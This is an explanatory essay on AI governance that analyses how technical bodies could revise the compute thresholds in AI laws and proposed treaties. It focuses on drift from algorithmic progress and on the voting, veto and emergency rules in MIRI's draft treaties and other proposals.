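# Expert Bodies With Power to Revise Prohibited AI Thresholds

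## Why an AI limit needs revising and who could revise it

An AI threshold is a line in a law or treaty that separates the AI systems a rule covers from those it doesn't. Most thresholds are numbers, and most of those count the calculations a developer performed to train a model. These numbers are easy to write down and fairly easy to check. But the relation between the number and what a model can do changes every year, so three years later the same number marks a different level of capability. Legislatures and treaty conferences rarely move that fast. Several proposals would therefore let a permanent technical body of experts change the number without a new law or treaty. Governments already use such arrangements for chemical weapons, ozone-depleting gases, whaling and computer exports.

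### What the thresholds measure

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, not a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips one week.

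A compute threshold is a legal line set at a given amount of training computation, or compute. A capability threshold is a legal line set by what tests show a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat the two as serving different purposes. Compute works as an early filter because developers can forecast it before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Capabilities track danger better but are harder to measure.

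Capability thresholds do not become outdated the way compute thresholds do, because an ability stays the same however little compute developers need to reach it. However, the tests used to measure that ability need replacing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction, after which they no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one.

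The legal effect of crossing a threshold matters as much as what the threshold measures. Crossing a regulatory trigger brings duties such as testing or reporting but leaves the activity legal, while crossing a prohibition line makes the activity illegal.

Every AI threshold now in law is a regulatory trigger. The EU AI Act and American state laws impose duties on developers, but none of them forbids anyone to train a bigger model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, though it may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. In the United States, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, across states including California, New York and Illinois, on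 making developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) found nowhere else in the country.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a treaty regime in which states ban every training run above a set amount of compute, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would weaken the ban. MIRI's draft treaty sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP.

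This use of compute goes against the advice of most people who study compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold to flag models for scrutiny, with later decisions based on better evidence. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk scored 1.20.

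Barnett relies on compute anyway because a compute limit stops a training run before the model exists. Tests can show what a model can do only after it exists, and by then copies of it are on many chips, with no known way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. That seems a good reason, but it makes setting the right number very important. A badly placed ban either stops harmless work or permits what it exists to prevent, whereas a badly placed trigger wastes effort or misses a model that regulators may still catch by other means.

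### How far a fixed number drifts

The main cause of drift is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same ability with less computation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* every year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP permits abilities that would have taken *C* × *r*^*t* FLOP at the start. Preserving the cap's original effect would mean lowering it to *C* ÷ *r*^*t* FLOP.

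For some time the usual value of *r* was 3, which came from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could, after three years, train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To keep the same effect, the cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to hardware. A model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

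Most newer estimates show faster progress. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability and found that the compute needed to reach a given level fell sixfold each year, though the result ranged from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models they used for calibration. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. The tenfold figure is the most useful single replacement for the old one because it is recent and is meant to cover all training compute. At that rate, a training run at the cap of 10^24 could achieve after three years what took 10^27 at the start, and the cap would have to fall to 10^21 to keep the same effect.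 Five A100 chips could do that much computation in about a week.

| Yearly fall in compute for the same ability | Estimate from | What a 10^24 cap permits after three years, in starting-year FLOP | Cap that keeps its original effect | Time for the cap to drift tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | the 2024 study | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 25 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 15 months |
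| 10× | Epoch AI | 10^27 | 10^21 | 12 months |
| 60× | MIRI, upper figure | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^18 | 7 months |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast because it ends with a cap that one A100 would reach in about four hours. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached. A treaty cap is mostly meant to keep developers from reaching new levels, and the catch-up rate may well be too fast for that purpose.

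A cap that stops training runs from growing might itself lower all of these rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes that help more as runs get bigger: the move to the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI puts the resulting rate of progress at 2.23× a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, but notes that this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10^18. It also credits much of the progress to better data, and a cap would not obviously slow improvements in data. A treaty might therefore have more time between revisions than the table implies, but its drafters could not count on it.

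Even on the middle estimates, a compute cap would slow AI progress but not stop it. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress with compute held fixed would supply about 0.3 of that (uncertainty range 0.1 to 0.5). Taken at face value, these figures imply that a perfectly enforced cap that nobody revised would cut the pace of improvement by a little under half.

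Training after the main run is another source of drift, because a little extra compute can make a model much more capable. Developers use this stage to fine-tune the model or train it to reason at length. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving it out of the count because it usually took about 1% of the compute of the main run. They also reported that such enhancements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

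The stage has since grown. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. California's law now counts later fine-tuning toward its threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The New York bill, as it stood then, also covered models made by distillation, which is training a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation can take very little compute. In an early case that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97% of the large one's abilities for 3% of the compute.

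The computation used to run a model also matters, because a model that samples many answers or reasons for longer performs better without extra training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model answering in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when it runs. None of the threshold regimes Ansari surveys counts this compute. Lowering the training threshold does not really fix the problem, because the extra ability arrives after training has ended. A technical body that could revise only a training threshold could only react to these gains. Barnett is somewhat less worried, because dangerous amounts of such computation may need large clusters, which a treaty regime would already be monitoring.

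### Lowering the line and raising it

These are all reasons to lower the threshold. Yet governments in Europe have been asking to raise theirs, and they understand the facts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. Each year more models therefore cross any fixed threshold, including models that are no longer remarkable. At that rate, a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced systems has to rise by a factor of 125 over three years, while one meant to keep a particular ability out of reach has to fall by a factor of 1,000 if Epoch AI's guess is right. Two thresholds that started at the same number would then be about five orders of magnitude apart.

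Heim and Koessler list other reasons to raise a threshold. Experience may show that models above it are harmless, cheaper chips bring start-ups and universities over it, and society may get better at coping with a given ability. They see algorithmic progress as a reason both to lower the threshold, because each FLOP becomes more potent, and to raise it, because more small developers come into range. They treat the rate of that progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall.

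Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the EU threshold raised to ease the burden on local firms. Pressure to raise it is likely to grow. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, private-sector experts leaned slightly against using compute thresholds even to pick out models for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other respondents were in favour (0.79). Pressure for a lower threshold comes chiefly from people who want a ban.

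A body can also lower a cap only so far before it becomes impractical to enforce, so lowering it buys time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask at what size of facility each method of enforcement stops working. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to break down before the other parts of enforcement. Barnett considers the extreme case of a dangerous model that someone could train on one consumer graphics card, where control through compute would probably be infeasible.

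### Who could revise it

A legislature can revise an AI limit itself, delegate that power to an agency, or write a formula that changes the limit automatically. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to correct even a formula. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues preferred panels drawn from several groups (1.08) and disliked leaving the choice to governments alone (−0.42) or companies alone (−1.43). Panels would still face conflicts of interest, which the experts agreed can influence the setting of thresholds (1.54, the second-highest agreement in the survey).

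Five questions make the arrangements in different fields comparable:

1. Who proposes a change?
2. Who decides on it?
3. How long does it take, from the proposal to the day it binds?
4. What is the default outcome, meaning the rule that applies if the deciders fail to agree?
5. Can anyone opt out, by a formal objection that leaves the objecting state unbound?

Whoever has the power to propose changes can also keep a change off the agenda, so the proposer is an obvious target for regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator by the industry it regulates. The danger is greater than usual here because a technical body would have to get much of its evidence from the companies it was judging. Epoch AI complains that outsiders often do not know how much compute a model took.

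The revision procedure must be fast enough for the figures in the last column of the table. A two-year procedure can roughly keep up with threefold yearly growth if it restarts as soon as it ends, but with tenfold growth the threshold will be off by a factor of 100 by the time each change takes effect. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs an update. However, frequent changes work against legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. For example, a training run that was lawful when it began in March could become illegal by May.

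If the old number stays in place by default, deadlock has opposite effects on bans and triggers. A ban gets weaker every year without a vote, so a state that wants a weak ban only has to block revisions. A trigger covers more models every year, so the firms and governments that want relief have to win a vote.

An opt-out makes it easier for states to accept majority decisions, because none can be bound against its will. But it could badly weaken a ban on training. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten everyone wherever it was built, and that states will probably hold back for long only if they trust their rivals to do the same. One objection from a state with enough chips might undo a change to the limit.

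## The MIRI draft treaties and their technical body

In 2025 MIRI published two versions of a treaty that would ban training above a set amount of compute and let a permanent technical body change that threshold. The first, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. In November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

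The two drafts share much of their wording but assign decision-making power differently. The book's treaty is open to every state and sets up an agency modelled on the one that runs the chemical weapons treaty. All the parties meet in a conference, 15 of them sit on an Executive Council, and a Director-General heads an expert staff called the Technical Secretariat. Under the November agreement, the Executive Council consists of the United States and China, and the experts work in a Coalition Technical Body, also under a Director-General.

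Both drafts are illustrations. The book's treaty comes from drafters who say they are not "well-versed in international law" and call their numbers best guesses, so gaps in the drafting are to be expected. Real negotiators would have to close these gaps, several of which determine whether the limit could ever be lowered.

### The limits and the reasons for counting compute

Both drafts ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit is 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer may train a model only under supervision. Its government must report the run in advance, and the technical body sees the code, gets access to the data, and can request copies of the model during training. Runs below 10^22 FLOP don't need permission. Both drafts count either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at 16-bit precision,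 whichever is higher, so developers can't lower the count by using less precise arithmetic.

For runs in the middle band, the book's treaty allows training to go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, though the agency can extend its review as often as it likes and the state can appeal. The November agreement instead requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve the run in writing at the training site, and either country may refuse. This change matters a great deal when the two countries disagree about the limit.

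MIRI's drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities. Tests come too late for that, as Barnett argued, so a capability limit would require forecasting a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws, the best available method, fall short. These formulas, which companies use to plan large runs, predict how a model's error on its training task falls as compute grows. Connecting that error to real-world abilities is notoriously hard. The formulas also hold only while training methods and data quality stay fixed, and both have been improving fast.

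Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could do AI research by itself. MIRI acknowledges that the 10^24 cap is a gamble that this much compute is too little to train either one with the methods known before the agreement. The 10^22 threshold is a second gamble, that this smaller amount is too little even with methods that somebody develops secretly afterwards. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

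MIRI set the cap a little below the compute used to train several strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A run at the cap would have cost about a million dollars. MIRI wanted a margin because it expected one or two years to pass before an agreement took effect. The limit on further training exists because by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't stop people from using those models but can stop large-scale modification of them. Sixteen H100 chips need about a week to reach 10^22, so hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident.

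### Who decides

The five questions from the previous section give this comparison.

| | Book's treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | The Director-General, for the Technical Secretariat | The Director-General, for the Coalition Technical Body |
| Who decides on it? | A 15-member council, by majority | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| How long does it take? | No time at all in an emergency; otherwise a vote once 24 hours pass without consensus | No time at all in an emergency; otherwise no timetable |
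| What if they fail to agree? | The old limit applies | The old limit applies after an emergency change; unclear for ordinary changes |
| Can a state opt out? | Only by leaving, with 12 months' notice | Only by leaving, with 12 months' notice |

The book's treaty gives the five permanent members of the UN Security Council five seats on its own council. The conference elects the other ten members by region for two-year terms. The Director-General first seeks consensus on a change. If there is none after 24 hours, the council votes, and the change passes with a majority of members "present and voting".

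The quorum is two thirds, or ten members, and when only ten are present, six votes are enough. The ten elected members can form a quorum alone, so six of them could lower the cap for the United States and China with neither country present. Even at a full meeting, eight elected members could outvote all five permanent ones.

The quorum also lets a minority block decisions. If six members stay away, only nine remain and the council can't act, even if all nine agree. The five permanent members would need to persuade one more state to stay away with them.

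The number of votes required may not be six, however, because the draft does not define "present and voting." In the UN General Assembly, the phrase excludes members who abstain. Under that definition, if four of the ten abstained, a vote of four to two would carry the change. The commentary on the same article instead describes the requirement as a simple majority of council members, which would be eight. A real treaty would have to settle the number, since one vote might decide whether a training run is a crime.

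The November agreement avoids this arithmetic because its council adopts decisions only by consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body decides. Scher and colleagues favor a small council because it reflects who leads in AI and because the agreement can respond more quickly if fewer states are needed to modify it. They expect that other powerful states might join the council later, though each new member would also have a veto.

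Control over the Director-General also matters, because that person alone holds the emergency power. Under the book's treaty, the council appoints and recalls the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. Under the November agreement, appointment and recall both seem to require the consent of the United States and China. If so, China could not remove a Director-General whom the United States supported, and no one would hold the emergency power if the two countries failed to agree on a successor.

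### An emergency cut, day by day

Suppose tests show that a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can do something that everyone thought would take far more compute. The Director-General decides to lower the cap from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Under both drafts, the Director-General may lower the limit alone if "inaction poses a security risk", and the cut binds immediately. On day 0 of a cut from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23, new runs between those two limits become illegal in every member state. Neither draft has a rule for runs already under way. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, so a developer most of the way through a lawful run of 8 × 10^23 would presumably have to stop.

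Under the book's treaty, the Director-General takes the cut to the council between days 1 and 29. The council may vote after 24 hours without consensus, so the matter could be settled by day 2. Making the cut permanent takes six of ten votes, so a five-to-five tie rejects it. It's unclear whether a rejection ends the cut immediately or lets it run to day 30.

Under the November agreement, the Director-General's emergency cut to a threshold can't last beyond day 30 unless both Washington and Beijing approve it. Each council member has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, with no stated exception for emergencies, so either country could claim the right to cancel the cut on day 1. However, the veto appears in the emergency clause only in connection with approval after thirty days. If the veto does apply from the start, the cut can last thirty days only if both countries tolerate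 it.

On day 30, the cap returns to 10^24 under both drafts unless the cut has been approved. Opponents of the cut can therefore restore the looser limit without a vote, either by having six members stay away from the 15-member council or, where there are only two members, by having one of them say nothing.

At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand H100s take about 12 days to perform 10^24 operations. A developer who waited for the cut to lapse after 30 days could therefore finish a run at the old limit around day 42, if it already had its approvals. Thirty days is long enough for a council to decide but far too short to hold back a determined developer.

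Neither draft stops the Director-General from issuing the same cut again on day 31. Under the November agreement, either country could veto it. Under the book's treaty, a council that opposed the cut could dismiss the Director-General, but a council without a quorum could do nothing, so thirty-day orders might replace the vote for months.

The technical body also has a less conspicuous power that might work better. If monitoring of supervised runs reveals worrying abilities or behaviour, the body can pause a run or a whole "class of training runs" until it judges them safe, and this power has no thirty-day limit. Pausing every supervised run above 3 × 10^23 would have nearly the same effect as lowering the cap.

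The November agreement goes further still, because its inspectors can block training runs. If China vetoed the cut, American inspectors could refuse to approve any declared run above 3 × 10^23 FLOP, including Chinese ones, and Chinese inspectors could do the same to American developers. If the council deadlocked, runs up to the old limit would therefore go ahead only if both countries allowed them. The drawback is that either country can stop all legal training above 10^22 FLOP for any reason, including retaliation.

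### Ordinary changes and silence

Outside emergencies, three articles of the book's treaty govern changes to the cap, and they don't quite match. The Technical Secretariat "proposes" changes under Article III, but "may modify" the limits under Article IV, following the process in Article III. Under Article XIV, the Secretariat needs a majority vote from the council. Taken together, these mean that the Secretariat drafts changes for the council to decide on, and the old limit stays if the council does nothing.

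The drafters expect that a real treaty might move the technical numbers out of the main text. If negotiators put the FLOP limits in an annex, an ordinary change would have to wait for the conference of all parties, which revises the annexes on the council's recommendation and normally meets once a year. That could undo much of the speed the draft is meant to provide.

The November agreement keeps the terms "proposes" and "may modify" but drops the majority vote. Instead, Article XIV makes the technical body's changes "subject to the Executive Council's veto power." This could mean either that a new limit takes effect only when both countries approve it, or that it takes effect unless one of them objects.

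The word "proposes" suggests that changes need approval, and so does the emergency clause. It would be odd to require both countries' approval for an emergency change after thirty days if ordinary changes needed none, because a Director-General could avoid the deadline by never declaring an emergency. But the commentary on Article III describes the body as making decisions subject to a veto. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the agreement from May 2026, likewise describes the body as updating the FLOP limits when needed, subject to the council's veto. MIRI therefore probably intends silence to count as consent, although the clauses don't guarantee this.

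If silence counts as consent, the agreement still lacks the rules needed to make that work. It sets no deadline for a veto, no duty to notify the two governments, and no date on which a new limit becomes final. A country might try to veto a change a year after developers had adapted to it. MIRI did include deadlines in the book's treaty, where silence approves a training run after 30 days and a council-recommended amendment after 90. A one-sentence provision setting a similar window for changes to the cap would settle the matter.

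A country that openly opposes a change can block it whether the rule requires both countries to approve or only that neither objects. The two rules produce different results when a government is divided, distracted, or willing to tolerate a stricter limit that it would not want to endorse in public. Letting a deadline pass is much easier than voting for a cut that hurts one's own companies, so these cuts go through if silence is enough but fail if both countries must vote yes. An increase that nobody noticed in time would also go through if silence is enough.

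### What else the body may revise

The compute cap is one of several interdependent thresholds that the technical body can change. It is most closely tied to the size of chip cluster that a state must declare and open to monitoring. Both drafts require this for any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough that somebody might detect it. If the body cut the cap to 3 × 10^23 FLOP and left the cluster threshold alone, the same chips could reach the new cap in about seven months. A large cut to the cap would probably require lowering the cluster threshold too.

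The authors expect that the body might need to lower the cluster size threshold to 8 chips. But they also think groups of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find, and MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

The November agreement adds a whitelist of approved training techniques. A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on the list, and inspectors check the code. If the United States and China deadlock, a new technique stays illegal until the body adds it, whereas a compute cap stays at the looser number. The whitelist is the only part of the agreement that such a deadlock would not weaken over time. But removing a technique also takes a decision, so a listed technique that turns out to be more powerful than expected would stay legal during a deadlock.

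Under Article VIII the body also defines restricted research, decides which of it governments must monitor and which they must ban, and can move research between the two categories. Restricted research includes better methods for training general AI systems, training across many scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. The November agreement narrowed the restrictions to research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier, and it explicitly protects applied work in fields such as medical diagnosis and materials science. In an emergency, the Director-General may change these definitions immediately, on the same thirty-day terms as the FLOP limits.

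The restriction on research offers less legal certainty than the cap, because a developer can compare a training run with a number while a researcher has to guess whether an idea would "significantly increase" a model's abilities. Researchers may ask the body for a ruling, and both drafts also have each country stay in contact with people working near the boundary. Neither draft requires the body to publish its rulings or give notice of a change.

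Finally, the body can grant exemptions above the ban, for example for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology. In the book's treaty, an exemption needs two thirds of the council, while raising the cap for everyone takes only a majority, so it is harder to allow one large medical model than to raise the cap. In the November agreement, the technical body authorises exemptions by itself, subject to veto. That clause doesn't use the word "proposes", so a run can probably go above 10^24 if neither country vetoes it.

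### Test results as grounds for a revision

Both drafts provide the Director-General with evidence about when the limits need changing. Under Article XIII, the body may test any model that developers trained within the limits, and the results inform whether to revise the FLOP limits, cluster size, verification methods and research restrictions. Officials of the body run the tests at their own sites or in monitored data centres. They would look for dangerous abilities in particular fields and measure how much ability a given amount of training now produces. They might also find that a new way of prompting makes an old model much better.

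This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of threshold, since capability tests show whether the compute line is still in the right place. But the drafts don't specify a capability level at which the Director-General must act, or a formula for converting a test score into a new cap. A finding that a 5 × 10^23 model is dangerous would justify a cap below 5 × 10^23, but how far below would be a matter of judgement.

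The tests also cover only the models that developers declare, and under the November agreement those models may use only whitelisted techniques. Someone who had illegally discovered a much better method would be unlikely to submit it for inspection. The tests should therefore be good at showing what known methods can do but poor at revealing secret progress, the kind that could make the cap obsolete fastest. To detect secret progress, the body would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and national intelligence services.

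In both drafts, governments get at most a summary of the results by default, though the Director-General may release details if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. But the November agreement also obliges the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so the two countries that vote under it would see the full evidence. The 15 members of the other draft's council might have to decide whether to halt an industry based on a summary.

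### Does consensus protect the limit?

Changing a FLOP limit is supposed to be easier than amending the treaty, and in the book's version it clearly is. The council controls the FLOP limits, while amendments cover the purposes of the articles and the voting rules. Any state may propose an amendment, but a third of the parties must agree to consider it and every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within 90 days.

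The November agreement almost removes the distinction. Amendments need the council's consensus, so the same two countries that control the cap can rewrite the whole agreement, while other members may only send recommendations. The commentary still refers to "substantial support from the parties", which fits the older text better. Both drafts add a review conference every three years, but on the estimates in the previous section, a cap would lose its original force well before the first conference.

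Scher and colleagues claim that requiring consensus makes their agreement resilient to short-term pressure to relax the limits. In one sense this is right, because an American government under pressure from its AI companies could not raise the cap without China's agreement, and China could not raise it without America's. The book's treaty is weaker here. It makes amendments difficult, with the stated aim of protecting the thresholds, but a bare majority of the council, six votes, can raise or lower them without an amendment.

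A cap becomes looser over time even if its number stays the same, so a government that wants weaker limits only has to veto every cut. The consensus rule allows it to do so indefinitely, and the agreement is meant to last for decades if necessary.

MIRI relies on the research ban to prevent drift. If nobody develops better methods, the threshold keeps its meaning and the consensus rule protects it. But MIRI doesn't expect the ban to work perfectly, and gives progress "that cannot be effectively stopped" as a reason for the tests in Article XIII. Its claim about consensus therefore depends on how well the ban works. If the ban held progress to, say, 1.2× a year, an unrevised cap would take more than twelve years to drift tenfold, and a slow council might be tolerable, but it would not be at the rates of recent years.

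The veto does the most damage at the lower threshold, because one country could block lowering it, which is the revision the agreement would most need. Between 10^22 and 10^24, each country can still refuse individual runs if the cap becomes outdated, but runs below 10^22 need no approval. With tenfold progress each year, a 10^22 run would match one at the original 10^24 cap after two years, and with threefold progress it would do so in a little over four. Sixteen H100s can perform a run of that size in a week, and a state may leave that many undeclared.

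Apart from the thirty-day power, neither draft makes it easier to tighten the cap than to loosen it. A different default would, such as keeping an emergency cut in force until both countries voted to lift it. That would fit the drafts' purpose better, but it would also allow a Director-General and one country to hold down the other's AI industry indefinitely, and it's hard to imagine either government signing on those terms. The return to the old limit on day 30 is probably one of the concessions needed to get them to accept a technical body with emergency powers at all.

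### Criticism and the 2026 versions

The book's treaty addresses the objection that world leaders may not want to give technical experts this much power. It responds that experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions quickly, and suggests that negotiators could create a separate procedure for each definition, depending on how much it matters and how fast the technology changes. This seems better than the treaty's current design, because a routine correction to the list of monitoring methods is very different from a lower threshold that closes down a class of training runs.

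Other critics think the limits are too low. The cap is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's duties begin and a hundredth of California's, and neither law bans anything. A group of 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025, which caused no catastrophe. Some critics therefore suggest a cluster limit of 64 chips, which would still keep small groups decades away from the frontier. MIRI accepts that a limit set too low would waste a huge amount of value, and says it isn't committed to its specific numbers. But it holds that, given the uncertainty, the first limit should be well below the frontier.

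This exchange depends on what the revision procedure can do. If negotiators trusted the body to lower the cap quickly, they could start with a higher one. A weak procedure strengthens the case for a large margin at the start. The November agreement's procedure is weak because it has two vetoes, which makes its low cap easier to justify.

The opposite worry is that the true danger line might be far below any enforceable threshold. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could perform the computation in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues don't dispute this, but they doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and wouldn't want governments to do so. This is why they put so much weight on stopping the research.

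Another group would rather continue AI development under tight control than halt it. They object that the agreement has no plan for ending the halt and does not permit models strong enough for safety research. Defenders reply that the governing body can raise the limits or give researchers more compute once there is good evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting restrictions, including a safety field with a record of solving problems over several years and an established consensus that its methods work. None of these conditions appears in the articles, so raising the cap would depend on the same two-country agreement as lowering it. The exemption clause offers researchers an easier route, because the technical body could approve a particular project unless either government objected.

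Critics warn that central control of chips and the tracking of researchers could be used for political abuse. The drafters admit the risk, but argue that an uncontrolled race would concentrate far more power in whoever built superintelligence first, and that narrow authority, shared control and transparency could limit misuse. The drafting falls short on transparency in at least one place, since the body that defines banned research has no duty to publish its definitions.

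The 2026 versions leave the revision procedure unchanged. In a conference version of the November paper, which appeared in July, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues again state that the limits can change after the agreement takes effect and defend a small council as more flexible. They refer readers to the 2025 text for the articles, so the unclear wording about silence remains. The cap is still 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability has been falling sixfold to tenfold a year, a run of that size in July 2026 could achieve what would have taken about 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP the previous November.

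## Other AI treaty proposals and automatic formulas

MIRI's drafts are unusual in specifying how their limits would change. Most other AI treaty proposals name a starting threshold, acknowledge that it will go out of date, and include almost no procedure for changing it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Most of these thresholds trigger oversight. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory may work, and a few add another above which all work is prohibited.

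### A yearly conference

In 2023 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. Developers would have to show that they follow safety rules for AI above 10^21 FLOP, and states would ban both companies and militaries from developing AI above 10^24 FLOP.

The draft gives two bodies the power to revise these thresholds. Under Article III, the member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban. Under Article VI, an international agency adjusts both thresholds, but the treaty only commits states to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. Until the agency exists, this annual conference would be the only forum, and the draft sets no quorum, voting majority or rule for resolving disagreements. Under the general law of treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it,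 so a state that rejected a change could probably keep the old threshold.

Miotti and Wasil expected the thresholds to fall, and the draft states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. The ban could also end if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build superintelligence safely. With tenfold progress a year, the cap could become outdated by a factor of ten between meetings. The draft also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and, unlike MIRI's drafts, has no rule for converting the less precise arithmetic that developers mostly use.

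The companion policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), gives the job to a different body, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) MAGIC would set the first threshold, update it, and be the only organisation allowed to develop AI above it. Because it would be both regulator and developer, it would widen its own monopoly every time it lowered the threshold. This differs from the usual worry about technical bodies, which is that the industry they regulate will capture them.

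A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps*, the online post that presented the draft, objected to the exemption on other grounds. The commenter argued that if nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an international laboratory doesn't either, and that if the threshold is low enough for MAGIC to cross safely, states will want to cross it for their own projects. The draft treaty never mentions MAGIC, although the agency it proposes would both adjust the thresholds and do research on very powerful AI. Scholefield and colleagues rejected any such exemption in their proposal.

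### *A Narrow Path* and its red-team

Miotti later set out a longer plan with Bilge and colleagues in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first set up national regulators, require licences for models above a certain size, and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems. International institutions would follow, to stop rivalry between states from undoing the national rules. The plan's executive summary contains no FLOP figure or voting rule.

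Even if algorithmic progress were only threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall by a factor of about 3.5 billion over twenty years to keep its effect, to an amount that one A100 chip performs in a second. No revising body could enforce that cap, so a twenty-year plan has to slow algorithmic progress itself. The ban on AI improving AI is one way to try.

Readers called this ban too onerous. Its proposers replied that it covers only "found systems", which developers produce by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. One reader answered that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system. That seems right, since training a neural network is a form of mathematical optimisation.

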